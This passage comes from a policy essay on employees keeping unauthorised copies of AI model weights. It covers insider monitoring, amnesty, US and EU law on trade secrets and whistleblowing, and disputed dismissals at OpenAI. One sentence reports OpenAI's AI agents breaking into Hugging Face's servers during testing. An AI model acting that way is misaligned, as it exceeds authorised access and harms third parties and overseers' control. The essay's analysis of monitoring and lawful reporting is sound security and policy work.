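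The room had no security camera at the time. *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of placing recording device* (Tucker, 2026) reports that cameras elsewhere in the office showed Alfozan near the room almost a dozen times in September, although he had no authority to use it. The complaint also alleges that he had used a workplace tool to ask about meeting rooms and calendars. OpenAI then put a camera in the room, which allegedly recorded him checking behind the television. Staff later opened an unattended bag and found his wallet, his identification and a similar device.

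OpenAI says it used its own models "to understand the device and where it had come from", and that this identified the employee who had planted it. The company has not published how the models did this, and it has a commercial interest in the models appearing useful. If the statement is accurate, the models helped to trace a device that people had already found, which is much easier than picking one person out of thousands when nobody knows whether there is anything to find.

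None of this has been tested at trial. Alfozan is charged with using, or trying to use, a device to intercept conversations. Prosecutors say his computer held dozens of recordings made at OpenAI throughout September, according to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026). His lawyer says prosecutors have admitted finding no new evidence that he was stealing trade secrets or working for Saudi Arabia. A judge released him on a $1 million bond in late November. Prosecutors have asked the court to reverse that decision, according to KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy*. Jury selection is due to begin on 20 January.

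If the prosecutors are right about the recordings, the two days between installation and discovery are misleading, because the recording had gone on unnoticed for weeks. Alfozan also stood out because he was somewhere he had no authority to be, which wouldn't be true of a researcher with permission to open the weights. OpenAI said it had no indication that Alfozan had improperly accessed or taken any weights.

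### The hard drives behind the copier

Monitoring is most likely to catch a copy while someone is making it. After that, the company depends largely on the person keeping it to come forward, and their decision may depend on what they think will happen to them.

In spring 2000, two hard drives went missing from a vault in Los Alamos's X Division, where Wen Ho Lee had worked. They belonged to a team that responds to nuclear accidents and terrorism, and they held details of American, Russian, Chinese and French weapons. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Lost Los Alamos Hard Drives Found Behind Lab Copier*, an inventory had recorded them in place on 7 April. On 7 May, as a wildfire approached, two members of the team went to rescue the drives and found them gone. They waited 24 days to tell their superiors.

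The FBI opened a large investigation. In June the drives turned up behind a copying machine down the hall, in a room that investigators had already searched several times. One official thought that whoever had them "was afraid to come forward with all the attention" and had dropped them there.

Fear is a plausible explanation. Lee was in jail at the time, and his former colleagues could see what an accusation of mishandling secrets might lead to. But the official was guessing, since investigators did not know who had returned the drives or whether that person had taken them by accident or on purpose. A spy who had finished copying them would also have wanted to put them back unseen. The 24-day delay is better evidence of reluctance to report, though even that is less clear because the two scientists were also dealing with the fire.

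The case shows more clearly the harm done by silence. When the drives reappeared, Senator Richard Shelby, chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, said the government had to presume they were compromised. If an employee had admitted the mistake on the first day, investigators would have had to account for hours instead of weeks. The laboratory also had no record of who had taken what from the vault, so investigators could not work out for themselves who had taken the drives. Its director then ordered handprint readers for about 100 vaults and a log of everything removed from them.

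### Whether to offer an amnesty

The main argument for letting staff surrender private copies without losing their jobs is that an amnesty can recover copies that monitoring will never find, including those made before the company kept good records. An amnesty also makes it harder to blackmail someone who has kept a copy, because they can safely confess. And the company can ask each person why they made the copy, and might learn of a broken backup or a checkpoint that should have been on the preservation list.

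The main argument against is that people who expect to be forgiven have less reason to obey the rule. Suppose that an amnesty recovers a share s of all private copies. If the company offers it permanently, it leaves fewer copies in existence only as long as it multiplies the amount of copying by less than:

1 ÷ (1 − s)

An amnesty that recovers half of the copies is worthwhile unless it doubles copying, and one that recovers a fifth is worthwhile only if copying rises by less than a quarter. Nobody knows what share an amnesty would recover or how much it would increase copying, but the formula supports holding a single amnesty with a fixed closing date, preferably announced along with a new way to request authorised backups. People can't copy a model because they expect an amnesty they haven't heard of, though some will hope for a second one.

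Under a US aviation scheme, pilots who report a safety violation to NASA within ten days can often avoid a penalty, but only if the violation was inadvertent. Almost every private copy of model weights is deliberate, so a company that adopted the same rule for people who report their own copies would exclude those it most wanted to hear from.

Leniency also raises a question of fairness to colleagues who wanted to save the same model but obeyed the rule. A company can partly address this by suspending the copier's access to weights while letting them keep their job. It should not offer these terms to anyone who sold or shared a copy, or who comes forward only after investigators start asking questions.

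A company can promise not to dismiss someone who confesses, but it can't stop a prosecutor from bringing charges, and it may have to tell regulators. Delaney and colleagues note that California's SB 53 requires companies to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and that the EU's code of practice sets deadlines of 2 to 15 days for serious ones. Lawyers would have to work out whether a drive that never left a drawer counts. If the company is vague about what it can promise, staff who take legal advice before confessing will probably be told to say nothing.

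On balance, one amnesty seems worth trying at a company that has just improved its backups and has reason to think private copies exist.

### Why nobody can prove that a copy is gone

Suppose an engineer accepts the amnesty and hands over a drive. The company can use a cryptographic hash to confirm which checkpoint is on it, then shred the drive, but the engineer may have made other copies.

Companies often ask the person to sign a statement, and Google did so with Ding. According to the indictment, he signed one on 8 December 2023 declaring that he had deleted all of Google's information from his devices and accounts. He didn't mention the account that held the first set of uploads. The trial evidence showed that he downloaded the stolen files to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned on 26 December, so he made this copy after signing the statement.

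A signed statement still has some use, since it makes a later lie easier to punish. An examination of the person's devices, with their consent, is better evidence. It may show when they connected the drive and whether they copied its contents elsewhere. Suppose that one in ten people who surrender a copy have kept another, and that an examination would find 70% of these. If it finds nothing, the chance that the person still has a copy is:

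(0.1 × 0.3) ÷ (0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9) ≈ 0.03

The examination cuts the risk from 10% to about 3%, but no practical amount of searching will cut it to zero. Honest people can also leave copies behind. Their computer may have automatically backed up the file to an online service, or an old drive may still hold data they thought they had erased.

If the engineer encrypted the weights from the start, destroying every copy of the key makes even forgotten copies of the weights unreadable. The company still has to be convinced that the key is gone, as it would with the weights themselves, and the key is a much smaller file.

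So the company should record the model as possibly exposed, even after a full surrender, and keep checking whether it turns up on public sites. For the same reason, speed matters more here than it did for OpenAI, where staff had found a recorder with no known owner and it made sense to install a camera and wait. If the company already knows who has the weights, someone could copy them again while it watches.

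### What monitoring costs the people who are watched

A company could try to make up for this by watching its staff more closely, but closer monitoring may have drawbacks. *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Electronic Performance Monitoring on Work Outcomes* (Ravid and colleagues, 2022) combined 94 samples with more than 23,000 workers. It found no evidence that electronic monitoring improved performance, and a small increase in stress.

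Monitoring may even encourage rule-breaking. *Stripped of Agency* (Thiel et al., 2022) reports an experiment in which people who were told they were under surveillance cheated more than people who were not. Thiel and colleagues explain this by suggesting that monitored people feel less responsible for their own conduct. That would be a serious problem for an AI company, whose main protection against staff with legitimate access is their willingness to follow the rules. But both studies are about supervision of ordinary work, and engineers may feel differently about a log of who opens the weights, particularly if they agree that the weights are dangerous.

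The effect on dissent is harder to measure and probably worse. Software that searches messages for signs that someone is attached to a model or distrusts the executives will mostly find employees criticising the company. Its 1% of false alarms would fall heavily on safety researchers, whose job is to worry about what the company is doing. They would soon move those conversations elsewhere, and colleagues would have fewer chances to hear that somebody was planning to make a copy.

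A company can get most of the useful evidence about private copies without reading anyone's messages. It can record every access to the weights, investigate every large transfer and keep the records for several years. It can limit reading conversations to cases where it has a specific reason to suspect someone, and require a team outside the security department to approve any search of a named person's history. This approach would miss an engineer who talked about saving a model and then copied it during an approved task. A system that read everyone's messages might flag that engineer, but also many people who had only complained.

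Delaney and colleagues recommend that companies give regulators the details of their insider safeguards confidentially, since publishing them could help a malicious insider. A company can still tell staff which kinds of activity it records and who can see the results, without revealing what triggers an alarm. Employees who find out about monitoring by accident are likely to assume it covers more than it does.

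## Whether lawful channels make copying unnecessary

An engineer who could get a danger investigated, or a model preserved, without breaking any rules would have much less reason to copy the model's weights. Lawful routes exist for some of these purposes. An engineer choosing between these routes and keeping a copy on a private drive would first need to know how much legal trouble the copy could cause.

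### Why a good motive is rarely a defence

Lawyers distinguish intent, what a person means to do, from motive, why they want to do it. Under most US laws that could apply to a private copy, intent matters much more than motive. No court appears to have ruled on weights that someone kept for a protective reason, so lawyers would have to argue from the statutes and cases about other kinds of files.

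A company would probably start with civil trade-secret law. Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, a trade secret is information that is valuable because others don't have it and that its owner has taken reasonable steps to protect. The weights of a closed model fit this definition well. The owner can sue anyone who acquires the secret by improper means, including by breaching a duty of secrecy, and does not have to show that the person wanted to sell it or cause harm. Motive mainly affects the size of the award, because a court can add extra damages of up to twice the original amount if the taking was "willful and malicious".

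The federal crime of stealing trade secrets is harder to prove. Prosecutors must show that the person intended the secret to benefit someone other than its owner economically, and intended or knew that this would injure the owner. An engineer who keeps a copy of the weights on a drive, unused, as insurance against loss can argue that neither is true. A protective motive comes closest to being a defence here, but the argument weakens as soon as the engineer uses the model in a new job or gives it to a rival.

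Economic espionage carries up to 15 years in prison, compared with 10 for ordinary trade-secret theft. It requires no economic benefit, but the person must have intended or known that a foreign government or its agent would benefit. A jury convicted Linwei Ding of economic espionage in January 2026, but the judge overturned those convictions in August because he found no proof of such intent or knowledge. Someone who gave weights to a foreign state to prevent a monopoly would meet the requirement, even if their motives were idealistic. Theodore Hall gave away atomic secrets for that reason.

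In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held by six votes to three that a Georgia police sergeant had not violated the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law, when he looked up a licence plate for money. He had a valid login, but his department's rules forbade using it for private purposes. The Court reasoned that the Act covers people who enter files or databases that are off limits to them, whereas the sergeant had opened permitted records for a bad reason.

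A researcher with standing access to the weights probably does not break the hacking law by opening them to make a copy, but one whose access has expired probably does if they use a colleague's login, even with good motives. When a company replaces standing access with short-term permissions, more private copying could therefore also become a crime.

California's computer-crime law fills much of the gap because it covers anyone who knowingly accesses a computer and copies data without permission. A federal appeals court held in *United States v. Christensen* (2015) that people with valid logins can break it. OpenAI and Anthropic are both headquartered in San Francisco, so this law matters to many engineers who can access frontier weights.

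A person's state of mind matters even less in contract law. An engineer who has promised to keep company files on company systems breaks that promise by taking them home, whatever the reason. But a rule of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial markets regulator, bars companies from using confidentiality agreements to stop people reporting possible securities violations to it. OpenAI whistleblowers asked the SEC to investigate the company's agreements, according to Reuters' *OpenAI whistleblowers urge SEC to probe alleged restrictive NDAs* (2024).

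An engineer charged with a crime could also plead necessity, the defence that breaking the law was the only way to prevent a greater and imminent harm. American courts rarely accept this defence, and they ask whether the person had a lawful alternative, so better official channels would weaken it.

### The immunity for confidential disclosures

Congress made an exception for whistleblowers in the 2016 Act, at 18 U.S.C. 1833(b). Nobody is liable under federal or state trade-secret law for disclosing a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, if they do it solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. A person can also include the secret in a court filing made under seal.

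The exception has no size limit. In principle, an engineer could give investigators a complete set of weights if the weights were evidence of a crime. But the immunity covers only disclosure, so it does not protect someone who keeps a copy without disclosing it. The Act also does not excuse conduct that other laws prohibit, such as getting material through unlawful access. The engineer could still face a claim for breach of contract or a charge under California's computer-crime law.

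Timothy Loftus, an insurance employee, tested the immunity soon after it became law. He took documents from his employer, Unum, and gave them to his lawyer. When Unum sued in 2016, he asked a federal court in Massachusetts to dismiss the trade-secret claim. The judge refused, because the immunity was a defence that Loftus had to support with evidence, and the court did not yet know what the documents contained or how he meant to use them. So even someone who goes straight to a lawyer may have to defend a lawsuit before the immunity protects them.

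An engineer can get most of the benefit of copying the weights without taking anything. The engineer can describe the model, name the checkpoint and explain the concern to a lawyer or an official, who can then demand the file from the company.

### What courts make of employees who take documents

American courts have often decided whether an employer may punish someone for taking documents to support a complaint. They generally weigh several factors, and employees have won some cases and lost others.

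Kathy Niswander adjusted claims for Cincinnati Insurance from her home and had joined a lawsuit over unequal pay. When her lawyers asked for relevant documents, she sent them some confidential claim files, thinking they would remind her of how the company had retaliated against her. The company fired her, and in *Niswander v. Cincinnati Insurance* (2008), a federal appeals court ruled for the company. Niswander had obtained the files innocently and had shown them only to her lawyers, but they had nothing to do with unequal pay, and she had other ways to refresh her memory.

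The court considered how she got the documents, who received them, what was in them and why she handed them over. It also considered the company's privacy policy and whether she could have preserved the evidence without violating that policy.

Joyce Quinlan copied far more pages and had a better result in court. She was a personnel executive at Curtiss-Wright, an engineering company, and believed it had promoted a less qualified man over her because of her sex. She copied more than 1,800 pages, many containing confidential details about other employees, and gave them to her lawyers. One of them then used the man's performance appraisal to question a witness, and the company fired her. A jury awarded her millions of dollars.

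In *Quinlan v. Curtiss-Wright* (2010), New Jersey's highest court let the jury's finding stand, but on a narrow ground. The company could have fired Quinlan for copying the documents, but not for her lawyer's open use of one of them in the lawsuit. The case does not give employees permission to take files, though people sometimes cite it that way. In 2015 the same court allowed prosecutors to pursue Ivonne Saavedra, a school board clerk who had taken 367 documents for her own lawsuit against the board, although she could still argue at trial that she had a right to them.

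Of these cases, *Erhart v. BofI* comes closest to involving a protective copy. Charles Erhart, an internal auditor at a bank in San Diego, reported suspected wrongdoing to regulators and kept copies of bank records. The bank sued him, complaining among other things that he had sent material to his mother and used his girlfriend's laptop. In 2017 the judge declined to rule out his defence that public policy protects whistleblowers, saying the defence depended on whether he had reasonably needed the documents he took. In 2022 a jury awarded him $1.5 million on his own claims against the bank.

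Mary Cafasso copied nearly 11 gigabytes of files from the defence company General Dynamics to support a fraud claim. In 2011 a federal appeals court upheld the company's claim that she had broken her confidentiality agreement. The amount she took counted heavily against her. The court left open whether public policy might excuse some copying, but ruled that it did not excuse copying as indiscriminate as hers. The trillion-parameter model in the earlier examples is about 180 times as large as the files she copied.

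### One memo and a full set of weights

Suppose an employee receives a memo in which executives agree to hide a dangerous test result. The employee keeps a copy and gives it to a lawyer, who sends it to the state attorney general. Another employee takes home the full weights of a model after hearing that the company will delete it.

| What a court would ask | The memo | The weights |
|---|---|---|
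| How did the employee get it? | In the ordinary course of work | By moving it out of restricted storage |
| Who received it? | A lawyer and a public official | Nobody |
| Does it support a legal complaint? | Yes, directly | Usually not |
| How much harm could exposure do? | Some embarrassment or commercial harm | Permanent loss of control over the model |
| Did a clear policy forbid it? | Probably | Yes |
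| Was there another way to preserve it? | Perhaps, by noting its date and title | Yes, by asking for a hold or a legal order |

The employee with the memo has a good case but could still lose, as Niswander did. The employee with the weights has a weak case on nearly every question. In particular, if there is no complaint, it is hard to argue that keeping the weights was reasonably necessary for one.

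The case for copying the weights is stronger if they are the only proof of a serious crime and the employee delivers them to an investigator the same day. But it is safer to have a lawyer send the company a letter identifying the checkpoint and warning it not to delete the file. Once a company reasonably expects a lawsuit, it has a duty to keep relevant evidence, and a court can penalise it for failing to. Destroying records to obstruct a federal investigation can bring up to 20 years in prison.

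A determined executive might ignore the letter, so it protects the weights less reliably than an unauthorised copy would. But it can make deleting them legally dangerous within a day, while they stay on guarded servers.

### The protections written for AI staff

In June 2024 current and former OpenAI staff published an open letter calling on AI companies to protect employees who raise safety concerns internally or publicly (The Star, *Former OpenAI employees lead push to protect whistleblowers flagging artificial intelligence risks*, 2024). Part of the problem was that ordinary whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report illegal conduct, while much of what worries safety researchers is legal.

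California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, partly addresses this. It protects staff who report a developer when they have reasonable cause to believe its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. It also protects staff who report that a developer has violated SB 53. Staff can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with the power to investigate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and give monthly updates to the staff who use it.

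These protections cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticised late amendments for narrowing eligibility and weakening safeguards. The criticism is fair on private copies, because an engineer who maintains the storage system may be the first to notice that somebody is destroying evidence, yet may not count as a covered employee. California's general whistleblower law does protect that engineer, but only for reporting a suspected violation of law.

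European Union rules are broader. The EU's whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. It protects workers who had reasonable grounds to believe their report was true, whatever their motive. It can also protect them from liability for how they obtained the information, unless obtaining it was a crime in its own right, whereas the American immunity covers only disclosure. The European Commission's AI Office opened an anonymous reporting tool in November 2025. But the directive protects only people who report a breach, so it would not help someone who only stores a model.

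In the United States, Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025, but it remains a proposal. It would protect staff who report violations of federal law, serious dangers to the public, or security weaknesses that could let someone steal advanced AI technology. Employees who suffered retaliation could complain to the Department of Labor and, if the department took too long, go to federal court. Under the bill, an engineer worried that the company guards its weights badly would have a clear federal route to report this, which is a much better response than making another copy.

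There is little public evidence of how well any of these channels work. SB 53 requires the California attorney general to publish yearly anonymised information about reports from covered employees, but only from January 2027. Companies have their own reporting lines, and what is known about their use is not encouraging. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) describes a letter by members of Congress that cites *The New York Times*. According to the letter, two employees warned executives that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests, months before the company's AI agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face in July 2026. The executives replied that testing had to move fast so that the models could be released on time.

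### The three dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it had "parted ways" with three people. It alleged that they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* (2026). They were Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who all worked on safety.

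Later that month, Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) reported that the alleged sharing with an outside safety group concerned model designs. OpenAI suspected three safety researchers of leaking these to an outside expert over the messaging app Signal. Constantin reports that OpenAI fired them after it checked their personal phones and found disappearing messages switched on in chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

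After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI let researchers from Redwood and from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the risk of humans losing control of AI, examine its internal records. Korbak was METR's technical contact for this investigation, and Balesni was also involved, so some contact with outside researchers was part of their work. The dispute is about whether they went beyond what the company allowed.

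On 8 October, Korbak, Wang and Balesni published a reply, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, addressed to the bodies that oversee safety at OpenAI. They deny leaking to *The Information*, a news site that had written about new model architectures whose behaviour was supposedly harder to monitor, and write that the article harmed their work on limiting such designs. They add that OpenAI developed its rules for the investigation as it went along, and that Korbak made every effort to follow them. They also say that Balesni, who was working on an agreement between companies to keep models monitorable, consulted managers and removed sensitive details before sharing material.

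Wang's case was different. She had access to an executive's email for recruiting and, according to the letter, asked the IT department to remove that access when she no longer needed it, but the department did not. She then opened a sensitive email by accident and told the executive within minutes.

The researchers also complained that OpenAI had told them little. Korbak wrote that he learned in a meeting that he was losing his job because of how he communicated with METR, and that OpenAI gave him no details and nothing in writing, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Balesni called the firings "pretextual".

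OpenAI replied on 9 October that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). It told NPR that each researcher had violated policies more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company did not disclose specific violations. OpenAI also shared an internal memo in which a research leader agreed with the recommendations in the researchers' letter, including clear rules for working with outside groups.

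On 29 October, 20 Democratic members of the House of Representatives wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. They asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why it justified dismissal. They also asked Altman to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information, and to reply by 13 November.

Outsiders can't tell who is right without knowing what information OpenAI thinks the researchers shared. Disappearing messages are weak evidence because many people use them for privacy. They also destroy a record that might have cleared the three. OpenAI may have good reasons not to publish the details of a leak, but those reasons don't explain why it would withhold the details from the people it accused, if Korbak's account is accurate.

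The case concerns information rather than copied models. Neither the researchers' letter nor OpenAI's reported statements about the dismissals mention weights. It would be wrong to cite the three as examples of protective copying, or to treat the allegations against them as proven.

Their case still matters here because of whom they were talking to. The American trade-secret immunity covers confidential disclosures to officials and lawyers, and SB 53 covers reports to authorities and to certain people inside the company. Neither covers disclosures to METR or Redwood, even though they may understand a technical danger better than any official does. A safety researcher who talks to them therefore depends on the company's permission, which needs to be in writing. If staff come to believe that an ordinary conversation with an approved evaluator can get them fired, the threat of dismissal will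 deter them less from copying weights.

### Whether a trusted channel prevents taking

No study seems to have measured whether good reporting channels reduce the unauthorised copying of files. The nearest evidence is Stubben and Welch (2020), which analysed internal reports from roughly a thousand American companies and found that those with more reports later faced fewer lawsuits and paid less to settle them. A high number of reports may therefore indicate that staff trust the channel rather than that the company is unusually bad. But well-run companies may have both more reports and fewer lawsuits, so this doesn't prove that the channels reduced the lawsuits.

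Most people try the official route first. The SEC has reported that about four-fifths of the insiders who received its whistleblower awards had first raised their concerns within their companies. Award recipients all had successful cases, so they cannot represent everyone who sees something wrong, but the figure suggests that companies often get a chance to respond before an employee goes elsewhere.

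Employees also have good reasons to fear retaliation. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010) studied large corporate frauds in the United States and found that, in cases where the employee who exposed the fraud was named, 82% of those employees said they had been fired, forced out or given significantly different duties. A company that promises not to retaliate has to convince employees that it will behave differently, and one badly explained dismissal can make them stop believing it, even after years of promises.

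A failure of this kind may have helped lead Edward Snowden to take a huge number of NSA documents in 2013. Thomas Drake, a senior NSA official, had earlier taken complaints about a wasteful surveillance programme to government inspectors and Congress, and later spoken to a newspaper reporter. Prosecutors charged him in 2010 with keeping classified documents. The case collapsed the following year and he pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour. Snowden has said that Drake's treatment influenced him. He had reason to present his decision as forced on him, and officials dispute how seriously he tried the official channels. Even so, people who watch a colleague suffer for using a channel plausibly become less willing to use it themselves.

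OpenAI's 2024 dismissal of Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher, is a closer parallel, though the public knows it mainly from his side. *OpenAI #8*, by thezvi, recounts his version. Aschenbrenner said he had warned the board that the company protected its weights and secrets poorly against foreign theft. OpenAI later fired him over an alleged leak, which he said was a document he had shared with outside researchers for feedback after removing sensitive material. If his account is right, he reported weak protection of the weights without taking any, and a security team should want to keep employees who do that.

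A reporting channel can earn trust by producing visible results. The company can give the reporter a written decision with reasons, let someone outside the chain of command review that decision, and tell all staff each year how many reports led to a change. This would especially help an engineer who wants to expose a danger, because a successful report achieves much more than a secret copy of the weights could.

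### What no reporting channel can offer

Whistleblower channels are for reporting wrongdoing, and a company can usually delete its own models legally. An engineer who reports a planned deletion to the attorney general will probably learn that there is nothing to investigate. The exceptions are models that are evidence in a case or that the company has a binding duty to keep.

No American law recognises a model's moral status, and the company decides whether to consider the model's value to researchers or to people who are fond of it. Someone who fears that one company will dominate the world with its AI could approach competition authorities, which can investigate unfair conduct but would not give rivals a copy of the weights.

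Someone who wants to save a model needs a different channel, where they can ask for preservation without accusing anyone. The 30-day hold described earlier is one example. For models that might have moral status, a company could add a reviewer whose job is to argue for keeping them. Neither would satisfy someone who wants to own a copy and talk to it at home.

The company may still refuse. A written request would then help the engineer show a sincere motive for any later copy, since people who intend to steal rarely ask first. It would also prove that the engineer knew the company had said no.
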